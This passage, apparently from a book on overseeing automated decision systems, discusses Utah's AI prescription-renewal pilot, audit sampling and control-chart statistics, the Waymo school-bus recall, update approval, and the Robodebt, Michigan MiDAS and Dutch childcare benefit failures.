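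Most experiments on people and AI are too short to detect such a decline, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their averages don't measure whether people keep their skills. A decline could affect review considerably. If the invented reviewer's d falls from 50 to 30 percent while f stays at 2 percent, the machine error rate below which review does harm rises from 3.8 to about 6.3 percent.

An organisation can slow the decline in staff skills by having staff decide some ordinary cases without the machine. This means paying staff for work the machine could do and, if the machine is more accurate, accepting more errors in those cases. New staff need this practice most, because they may never have done the job without the machine.

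## Quality control while the system is running

Some organisations plan to withdraw their reviewers as evidence about a system builds up. They then have to find errors through samples of finished decisions, automatic alarms and reports of harm. Utah is trying this with prescriptions and has published the contract, so outsiders can see what the checks are.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic runs a chatbot that answers health questions and offers video visits with doctors. In Utah its software also renews prescriptions, which the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can set such rules aside temporarily so that a company can test a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms. Despite its title, all the parties signed it in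 October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The service went live in December, according to Deseret News (2026), and costs patients $4 per renewal.

The agreement lists 192 permitted medicines, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injections. The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

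A patient first proves her identity through an outside verification service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the photograph. It then searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, and the case goes to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and recommends renewal or review by a doctor.

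Cases outside the guidelines, or with conflicting information, must go to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

These rules can use only the facts the software has. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not her kidney function or why a hospital stopped one of them last week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. It still recommends encouraging patients to share their medical records rather than requiring it, partly because about a fifth of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider.

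The memorandum argued that the list already leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it also proposed requiring laboratory results for four drugs on the list, the diuretic chlorthalidone and three that prevent blood clots. Patients taking the clot-preventing drugs would also have to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. The office wanted to remove flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list.

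#### The plan to withdraw review

Schedule B of the agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Measures introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Approval rate, agreement with doctors, technical success |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
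| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, speed |

In phase one, a human is involved in renewal decisions. From phase two, these decisions are automated, and a patient may have taken the first pills before a doctor looks at her case. Phase three adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

Medical Economics (2026) and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* say that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the signed agreement counts the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and sets no quota for any class. The drug list has nine groups, so a quota of 250 for each group would mean 2,250 early reviews. With 250 patients in total and 192 drugs, many drugs will get one early review or none.

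Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10 percent sample in phase two. The agreement, however, requires doctors to review every decision in that phase, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) also describes clinician review soon after each prescription. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, but the signed version requires full review for 1,000 patients.

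Schedule B lists measures but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy did set pass marks for a later pilot, in which a company called Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. The rate at which doctors agree with the software must exceed 98 percent for the first 250 requests and 99 percent for the next 1,000.

#### The first results

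Doctronic's results for its first five months came out in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor to review these agreed with 91 percent of the recommendations. In the rest, the first doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97 percent of the time. When the software declined to renew on clinical grounds, doctors agreed with 69 percent of its decisions and called the rest overly cautious.

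Doctronic's own doctors made all these judgements. The second doctor saw only cases the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Both doctors also relied on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney diagnosis, the software and both doctors could approve the same unsafe renewal. The 97 percent shows that the software usually reached a conclusion a doctor would accept from the same answers, which is useful but doesn't show that the renewals were safe. Both figures are below the 98 percent that Legion has to meet, though the state may count agreement differently.

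*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) gives later figures, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made between January and September. 72 percent of 2,317 would be nearly 1,700, so the 72 percent must describe a different set of cases. Many requests presumably ended before the software made a recommendation, for example because the drug was not on the list or the patient gave up. Two doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the reviewed renewals. If doctors reviewed nearly 600, that is a little over 2 percent, roughly in line with the company's own figure.

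#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had heard about the agreement only when the service was already running. They also argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps refilling a drug without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

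The state refused the next day. It pointed out that doctors were still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if safety fell short. The doctors' approvals address the board's worry about the present but not about phase three, when most renewals would go out without a doctor's approval. The board is only advisory and could not stop the pilot itself. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

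Doctronic's founders replied that the existing system is more dangerous because patients go without medicine when they can't get a renewal in time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. Comparing the two risks is fair, but the pilot hasn't yet produced the data to do it. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said the state had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

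In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to fully automate renewals soon. By October, the state had asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the company's data. The original 12 months ended that month, but Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients in November, so the state has presumably extended it.

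Utah is expanding the programme. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The state's partners include University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The pilots will have outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), which would avoid one weakness of the Doctronic figures.

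### What an audit sample can detect

Phase three depends on an audit sample, a set of finished decisions that reviewers check to estimate how often the system errs. If the system errs in 1 percent of cases, a random sample of 50 has about a 60 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no errors. At that error rate, reviewers need about 300 cases for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error, by the rule of three.

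The number of cases matters far more than the percentage. The table assumes that doctors check 10 percent of renewals, the upper end of Utah's range.

| Renewals a month | Cases checked | Chance of seeing no error if 1% are wrong | Chance of seeing no error if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 6 or 7 | 94% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 37% |

Doctronic completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, or at most about 65 a month, which is close to the first row. At that pace, doctors checking 10 percent of cases would need nearly four years to reach 300, and those checking 5 percent would need more than seven, but the agreement can last at most two years. A doctor who spent five minutes on each case could check all 65 in under six hours a month, so a service this small has little reason to check only a sample. If volume rises to 10,000 a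 month, checking even 5 percent is more than enough to find a 1 percent error rate. A contract should therefore set a minimum number of cases as well as a percentage.

These calculations assume that the reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only half, as the reviewer in the invented example did, a 1 percent error rate looks like 0.5 percent, and the sample has to double to about 600.

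Finding an error is also easier than measuring how common errors are. If 3 cases out of 300 are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent. The organisation would know that its system makes mistakes, but the true rate could plausibly be a fifth of the estimate or nearly three times as high.

#### Sampling the risky cases more heavily

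A purely random sample contains few of the rare cases that can do the most harm. Suppose a service renews 10,000 prescriptions, of which 300 are for blood thinners. A random sample of 300 renewals would include only about nine for blood thinners. The service could instead check 150 blood-thinner renewals and 150 of the others.

If doctors find six errors in the 150 blood-thinner renewals they check and one in the 150 others, the combined rate is 7 in 300, or 2.3 percent. That is much too high for the service as a whole because the sample contains so many blood thinners. To correct for this, the service scales up each group separately. Six errors in 150 imply about 12 among all 300 blood-thinner renewals, and one in 150 implies about 65 among the other 9,700. The overall estimate is therefore 77 errors in 10,000, or 0.8 percent. The 4 percent rate for blood thinners should worry the service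 more, and a random sample of all renewals would probably have missed it.

Doctronic's plan also has a second language model check every conversation. This covers all cases at little cost, but the checking model may have the same weaknesses as the first, and neither can take into account a blood test that isn't in the data. Such a model is most useful for choosing additional cases for a doctor to review. Random sampling has to continue alongside it, because only the random sample can show what the checking model misses.

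Checking renewals also reveals nothing about patients whom the software wrongly turned away. Those are false positives, and somebody has to sample them separately.

### Control charts and drift alarms

Even a stable system has good and bad months. Factories have used control charts to tell chance variation from real change since the 1920s, when the physicist Walter Shewhart devised them for telephone equipment. The same charts also work for monitoring decisions.

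If reviewers check 400 decisions a month and the normal error rate is 2 percent, they expect eight errors. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.02 × 0.98/400), or 0.7 percentage points. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above normal, or 4.1 percent, so the chart raises an alarm at 17 errors or more. Chance alone would cause a false alarm in about one month in 300.

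Keeping false alarms this rare makes the chart slower to detect real changes. If the true error rate doubles to 4 percent, the chart has a little over a 40 percent chance of raising an alarm in any given month, so it takes two or three months on average to detect the change. With only 50 checked cases a month, it takes about seven months.

A cumulative sum chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it carries part of each month's excess forward. One version adds each month's errors to a running total and subtracts an allowance, here 12, which is halfway between the normal 8 and the doubled 16. The total can't go below zero, and an alarm sounds when it passes 5. If three months have 14, 15 and 13 errors, the total goes from 2 to 5 to 6 and sets off the alarm, even though no single month reached 17 errors.

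#### Alarms that need no reviewer

Software can also monitor the cases themselves for drift, which is distribution shift that builds up over time. A drift alarm compares recent cases with those in the original test. Lenders often use the population stability index. They divide applicants into bands, take each band's share at the time of the test (e) and its share now (a), and add up (a − e) × ln(a/e) over all the bands.

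If 20 percent of applicants used to have low scores, 60 percent medium scores and 20 percent high scores, and the shares are now 40, 45 and 15 percent, the population stability index is about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, lenders ignore values below 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as a major change, so a value between the two calls for a closer look.

Such alarms work within hours, cost almost nothing and are well suited to catching sudden failures, such as a broken data feed that leaves the income field empty. An organisation can also chart the system's outputs. If Doctronic's software normally recommends renewal in 72 percent of cases but one week recommends it in 90 percent, somebody should find out why before the next batch goes to pharmacies.

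But a change in the cases doesn't prove that the decisions are worse, and decisions can get worse without setting off a drift alarm. If researchers discover that two common drugs are dangerous together, the same patients will give the same answers as before, so the alarm won't go off, but renewals that were right last month will be wrong. Someone has to follow the medical news and update the rules.

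### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A control chart requires known outcomes, and for many decisions these take months to arrive. If a lender counts an account as bad once it is 90 days behind, it can't identify any bad accounts among this month's borrowers for at least three months. It can look for earlier signs by comparing groups of borrowers at the same point in their loans. If 2 percent of January's borrowers were 30 days late after three months, and 3.5 percent of June's were, the lender has a warning long before most of the defaults. Because early lateness is a proxy for default, the lender must keep checking that it predicts default.

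A screening clinic could invite a random sample of patients with negative results for a specialist's examination within weeks, instead of waiting a year. This costs money and means an extra appointment for healthy people, but it is the only quick way to count missed cases.

Prescription renewals are even harder to monitor. A patient who bleeds after an unsafe renewal may go to a hospital where nobody knows who authorised the drug. Doctronic must tell the state about complaints and about harm "of which Participant becomes aware", and patients receive contact details for complaining to the state directly. Neither route works if nobody connects the injury with the renewal. The state could find more cases by matching renewals with hospital records a few weeks later.

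At three months the state said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic has since said there were no adverse events. This is reassuring but weak evidence. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would still be about a 55 percent chance of seeing none in 600 renewals, even if every injury were reported. Doctors were also checking the renewals beforehand, so the results reflect their checks as well as the software.

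Near misses are valuable to report because they are more common than injuries. Doctronic sent the state some of these reports, in which it rated each disagreement between its software and a doctor by the harm that could have resulted. No rating was above "minor-to-moderate". Ratings by an independent doctor would be more convincing, but the company's own can still show which kinds of mistake recur.

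### Deciding in advance when to stop

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. A stopping rule sets in advance what result will pause the system, who can pause it and what happens to cases in the meantime. Without one, managers who have invested in the system must decide under pressure whether each bad result is serious, and they can always delay the decision by waiting for another month's data.

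Utah's office can end the Doctronic agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't specify an error rate or kind of injury that would lead the office to do so. In its reply to the medical board, the state said the pilot must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two, but it didn't give a number there either.

To pass Legion's first stage, the software must reach above 98 percent agreement in 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. Software with a true agreement rate of 99 percent has about an 89 percent chance of passing, but a true rate of only 97 percent still gives it about a 13 percent chance. The second stage is much stricter, allowing at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. Software with a true rate of 98 percent would pass it less than 1 percent of the time. But the pharmacies have already received the prescriptions by then, so the more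 reliable test comes too late to protect those 1,000 patients.

A good rule sets different responses for different kinds of failure. If the software probably caused even one death or serious injury, it should pause renewals of that drug at once, whatever the overall error rate. After an alarm on the control chart, doctors might instead go back to reviewing every renewal while staff look for the cause. That requires available doctors. If the company has let them go, patients will run out of medicine when the software is paused, so managers will be reluctant to pause it.

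### The school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo taxi going around such a bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the following month.

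School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record passing cars. By late November, the school district had counted 19 times since the start of the school year that Waymo's cars had illegally passed a bus. At least five happened after Waymo had told the district about software changes to fix the problem. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo declined.

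In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. A recall of driverless cars usually means a software update, and Waymo had already installed this one by mid-November. The company could correct the whole fleet in days because no car had to go to a garage.

The district reported more violations after the recall repair, and the remote worker's wrong advice to a car about a bus came in January 2026. Fixing the software's own judgement could not have prevented that error, so the company also had to look at what its remote staff could see and how it trained them.

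Waymo's overall safety record did not reveal the fault. Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they did not appear in the injury figures, and the federal crash-reporting rule did not cover them. The evidence came from a bystander and from cameras that the school district had installed to monitor other drivers. Organisations that monitor only the harms they expect need outside sources like these, so they need to make it easy for strangers to report what they saw.

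To confirm a repair like this one, the company needs to count encounters with stopped school buses as well as violations. A month without violations is weak evidence if it falls in the school holidays. If cars had been passing one stopped bus in 50, the company would need about 150 encounters without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate had fallen below that level. The encounters should include buses at odd angles, at dusk and on wide roads, since a repair may work only in the situations that led to the complaints.

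### Why an update can void a test

A fix changes the system that testers measured. A car that now stops for more buses may also stop for parked ones and get hit from behind. The effects are hard to predict in a learned model, because retraining on new examples can change its answers to unrelated cases. Changing a drug list or a language model's instructions can have similar effects.

Doctronic's plan calls for regular updates and for using clinical outcomes in training, but it doesn't require the count of 250 patients to restart after a change. The software that decides alone in phase three could therefore differ from the version that doctors reviewed in phase one. One of the founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because doctors found many of its refusals too cautious. This may help patients, but the system would then approve cases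 that the reviewed version refused, and the 91 and 97 percent figures don't cover those cases.

Repeating the whole test after every small change would be too expensive, and it might discourage companies from repairing faults. A cheaper method is to run the old and new versions on the same past cases and examine only those where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 120 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and doctors who check those 120 find the new version right in 80 and the old one right in 40. The new version makes 40 fewer errors on the 10,000 cases, and nobody had to check the other 9,880. Both versions may be wrong in some of those, so the comparison measures the change in errors but not the total error rate.

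Developers can then run the new version silently beside the old one on live cases, and after that let it decide a small share of them, perhaps 1 percent, before releasing it to everybody. They also need to keep the old version ready in case they have to switch back. They should record which version made each decision, because otherwise nobody can tell which patients a faulty update affected.

An organisation that rents a model from another company has less control. If the supplier updates the model without notice, earlier tests may no longer apply. The organisation can ask for a fixed version in the contract, and it can run a set of cases with known answers every day to detect unannounced changes.

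#### Approving changes in advance

A US medical device maker normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that the maker wants to retrain several times a year. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on using it for AI two years later.

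The maker submits the plan for approval along with the device. The plan describes the specific changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks the changes bring. The testing part covers where new data will come from, how the maker will retrain the model, what results the new version must achieve and how users will learn about it. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. If an update fails the plan's tests, the maker can't release it this way.

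The maker of a retinopathy device might, for example, plan to adapt its software to a second camera. The plan could require a new study in which the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity stays above 80 percent. If the lower end were 78 percent, clinics would keep using the first camera. The plan would not cover using the device to look for glaucoma, because that would change the device's purpose.

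The FDA judges the method for making updates beforehand and doesn't approve each update, so a weak plan can let through many weak updates. If a maker tries 20 versions on the same test images and releases the best, part of its score will be luck. The maker needs to keep the test images away from its developers and regularly add new ones. Also, if each update is allowed to be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity by ten points even though every one of them passes. Comparing each new version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents this.

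Doctronic may not need such a plan. Its executives regard the software as part of medical practice, which the states regulate, and they would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah could still include a similar plan in its agreement, listing the updates Doctronic may make freely and those that send the pilot back to phase one. Similarly, a group of Chinese laboratories resets its count of clean reports to zero after finding a fault in a rule.

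## Correcting wrong decisions and assigning responsibility

Fixing a rule protects only the people whose cases come later, so somebody also has to find those the system has already wronged and undo the damage.

Suppose a lender's software refuses a woman a credit card because the credit bureau has merged her file with the file of someone with the same name. She first needs notice of the refusal, sent to an address she still uses, and a specific reason. If she has never had a car loan, she can spot the mistake when the reason given is "three late payments on a car loan", but not when it is "score too low". It also matters who has to supply the evidence, because the bureau can check who took out the loan, while she can hardly prove that she didn't. Her appeal then has to reach someone with the authority to re-examine the facts and change the decision. If the appeal succeeds, the lender has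 to reverse the refusal and the bureau has to correct the file, or the next lender will refuse her too. Finally, somebody should search for other people whose files the bureau merged in the same way.

People drop out at each stage. If 70 percent of the people who reach each of the first four stages (notice, reasons, evidence and appeal) get through it, only 24 percent of those wronged end up with a corrected decision. Only the final stage, the search, helps the other 76 percent.

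### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to claim back social security payments. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures didn't match and the person failed to explain the difference when asked, the system recorded a debt.

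The averaging was at fault because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and claim benefits for the next 13, truthfully reporting no income while on benefits. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software would calculate that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight and owes A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

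Income averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income is steady. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) says that before Robodebt, officials used it rarely, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. It also describes a 2014 analysis in which the Department of Human Services found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but the result should have stopped the project. Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed government data for the Royal Commission, warned about averaging in 2017. He had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that", he told ANU Reporter (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

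#### The burden of proof

Robodebt made recipients disprove debts that a government would normally have to prove. Clarke's case study of the scheme describes how they had to produce documents for income earned years earlier. Someone who had worked in a café that had since closed might have no way to get old payslips. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reports that the Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the scheme's online phase calculated debts and notified people of them.

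*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the automated scheme raised 20,000 debts a week, compared with 20,000 a year when staff calculated them. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, partly by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts. Carney gives a higher figure of 526,000 people, with 794,000 debts between them.

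#### Rulings that changed nothing

Recipients could appeal to an independent tribunal, which could make a fresh decision. The tribunal ruled in 424 cases that the use of averaging was wrong, according to a Royal Commission figure that a minister cites in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. It accepted averaging in another 114 decisions, but The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the Commission's finding that the tribunal had not considered the relevant law in those decisions.

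The government appealed none of the 424 rulings and continued averaging. Carney, a law professor who made some of the rulings in 2017, argues that it avoided appeals to keep the rulings from public view. Carney has an interest here, but the Commission also found that the department felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning. The manager of the department's appeals branch testified that its 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)), which is about 33 decisions per person.

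The scheme ended only after the Federal Court declared in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The appeals had helped the people who brought them, but no one was responsible for working out what the rulings meant for everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Commission's finding that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or bringing significant ones to senior officials.

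#### Findings and compensation

The Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The 2015 proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then.

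The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review and let independent experts examine the rules. It also recommends that they stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless a law expressly allows them to continue, and that they bring important tribunal rulings to senior officials. Australia's new tribunal, which replaced the old one in 2024, can refer a systemic fault to the department responsible. The department then has three months to report what it has done, but Carney points out that nothing guarantees it will correct the fault.

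The government refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts and paid a further A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. Evidence from the Royal Commission led to a second settlement, which Beach approved in June 2026. It provides another A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The company that helped fund the case receives A$35 million of the compensation. People who repaid an unlawful debt can generally take A$1,750 without proving any loss. They can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some people who became psychiatrically ill after a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them.

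About 125,000 people registered for the new robodebt settlement, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026). That is at most 29 percent of the 433,000 who received unlawful debts. The first settlement did not require people to register, and one objector warned the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to. Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individual claims are expected to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026). The government had hoped robodebt would save A$1.7 billion over five years, but The New Daily puts its cost so far at more than A$2.4 billion.

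### Michigan's fraud software

The US state of Michigan made a similar error and also accused people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to search claimants' records for discrepancies and decide whether the claimants had committed fraud.

*Cahoo v. SAS Inst.*, a ruling in one of the resulting lawsuits, describes an "income-spreading" formula that averaged a claimant's quarterly income across all 13 weeks. If someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks and nothing in the other nine, the formula would show $400 in every week, including the weeks when the person correctly claimed benefits.

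According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, a discrepancy triggered a flag and then a questionnaire, and a logic tree (a fixed series of yes-or-no rules) turned the answers into a determination. MiDAS could then seize tax refunds and part of the person's wages. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the software found fraud if a claimant did not return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. Failing to reply is poor evidence of fraud, and because the agency also ran MiDAS on claims up to six years old, some questionnaires probably went to people who had long since found work and moved house.

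Michigan's first review of the unemployment fraud cases found that 93 percent were wrong, according to *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (Michigan Public, 2017). *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* (InsuranceNewsNet) specifies that this rate applies to findings no person had reviewed. The error rate for all findings seems to have been lower but still very high. MiDAS made about 50,000 fraud findings, and *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

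Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the unemployment agency had failed to give people accused of fraud adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). A 2017 settlement introduced safeguards to ensure that claimants hear about an accusation and have time to respond.

The state reimbursed people for the money it had taken, but by then some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. A later $20 million settlement compensated about 3,000 people for such losses, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that a judge gave final approval 15 months after the state agreed to settle. The 3,000 were less than a tenth of the people falsely accused, and the State of Michigan's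 *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) shows that a court ruling had restricted who could take part.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Involving officials in Robodebt or MiDAS decisions would probably have stopped many false debts. In the Netherlands, officials took part, but tens of thousands of parents still suffered.

Dutch parents receive an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of the inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they did not know what to look for.

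If an official found a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, the authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back. A parent who had underpaid the childcare provider by a few hundred euros could owe tens of thousands. The authority believed the law required this all-or-nothing rule, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court agreed. Parents could therefore get notice, see an official and reach a judge, and still lose, because officials and judges all applied the same harsh rule.

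A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each.

It is hard to say how much of the harm the model caused. The all-or-nothing rule was older than the model, and officials also ruined families through fraud investigations that began without the model. But the model selected people for close examination, and the rule made any mistake officials found extremely expensive.

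A reviewer can correct an error only if they apply a better standard than the system does. Maarten Bouwmeester, a Dutch researcher whose work Carney cites, attributes failures of oversight in automated welfare to causes including complicated rules, political pressure and a lack of legal aid. Adding officials would not remove any of these causes.

### What appeals reveal

A mistake about a rule affects every case that meets the rule's conditions when it is built into software, whereas a caseworker who makes the same mistake gets only her own cases wrong and her colleagues may get theirs right. The software's errors also accumulate while the first appeal is pending. According to the Ombudsman, the tribunal took a median of 16 weeks to resolve a Services Australia case in 2023–24. At 20,000 debts a week, Robodebt could have issued another 320,000 in that time.

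An algorithm's uniformity should also make its errors easier to correct. Once someone finds a fault, they can search the records for everyone it affected, provided the records show how the system reached each decision. Robodebt's records did not show which appeals involved averaging. According to Carney, staff had to search debt files by hand for the Royal Commission, looking for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings.

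#### Few appeals do not mean few errors

Carney calculates that only about one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Many people did not understand the calculation, could not find old payslips or were afraid of the government, so officials could not take the low rate as evidence that the other recipients accepted their debts.

The share of appeals that succeed, known as the reversal rate, is also easy to misread. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, a the chance that someone appeals a wrong decision and b the chance that someone appeals a right one. If the tribunal always gets the answer right, the reversal rate is

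e × a / (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

The table compares two invented agencies. The first deals with people who have little money or time, and the second with companies that employ accountants.

| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 100 (1%) | 100 (10%) |
| Appeals against right decisions | 90 (0.1%) | 99 (0.1%) |
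| Reversal rate | 53% | 50% |

The agencies receive almost the same number of appeals and lose about the same share of them, but the first makes ten times as many errors. Neither can work out e from its appeals, because it doesn't know a or b. To estimate e, each agency needs an audit sample that includes decisions nobody appealed.

The number of decisions reversed on appeal sets a minimum for the number of errors, assuming the tribunal was right, and a sudden rise after a software update is a good reason to investigate. In Michigan, the auditor found that only 8 percent of appeals had upheld the finding of fraud. That should have been enough for the state to stop the automatic seizures while somebody checked, even though a 92 percent reversal rate on appeal does not prove that 92 percent of all findings were wrong. The state's later review came to nearly the same figure.

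The reasons for reversals can be more informative than the reversal rate. If a tribunal cancels a debt because one payslip was missing, the ruling may affect only one person. But if it rules that an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, the reasoning applies to every debt based on averaging alone. The first such ruling should have prompted a review of all those debts.

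Agencies can also hide faults by settling appeals. If an agency settles whenever an appeal looks strong, the tribunal hears mainly weak cases and the reversal rate falls, while the software keeps making the same errors. The Ombudsman therefore wants agencies to report settlements and withdrawals to senior managers every quarter, along with reversals. None of the four agencies it examined in 2024 had published a commitment to learning from tribunal cases.

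### Who answers for the harm

The organisation that operates a system is usually the best one to hold responsible for its errors, because it decides to use the software, sets the threshold and can switch the system off. Making the organisation pay for errors also affects where it sets the threshold. If the invented lender had to compensate good customers it refused, R in its threshold formula would rise and it would refuse fewer of them.

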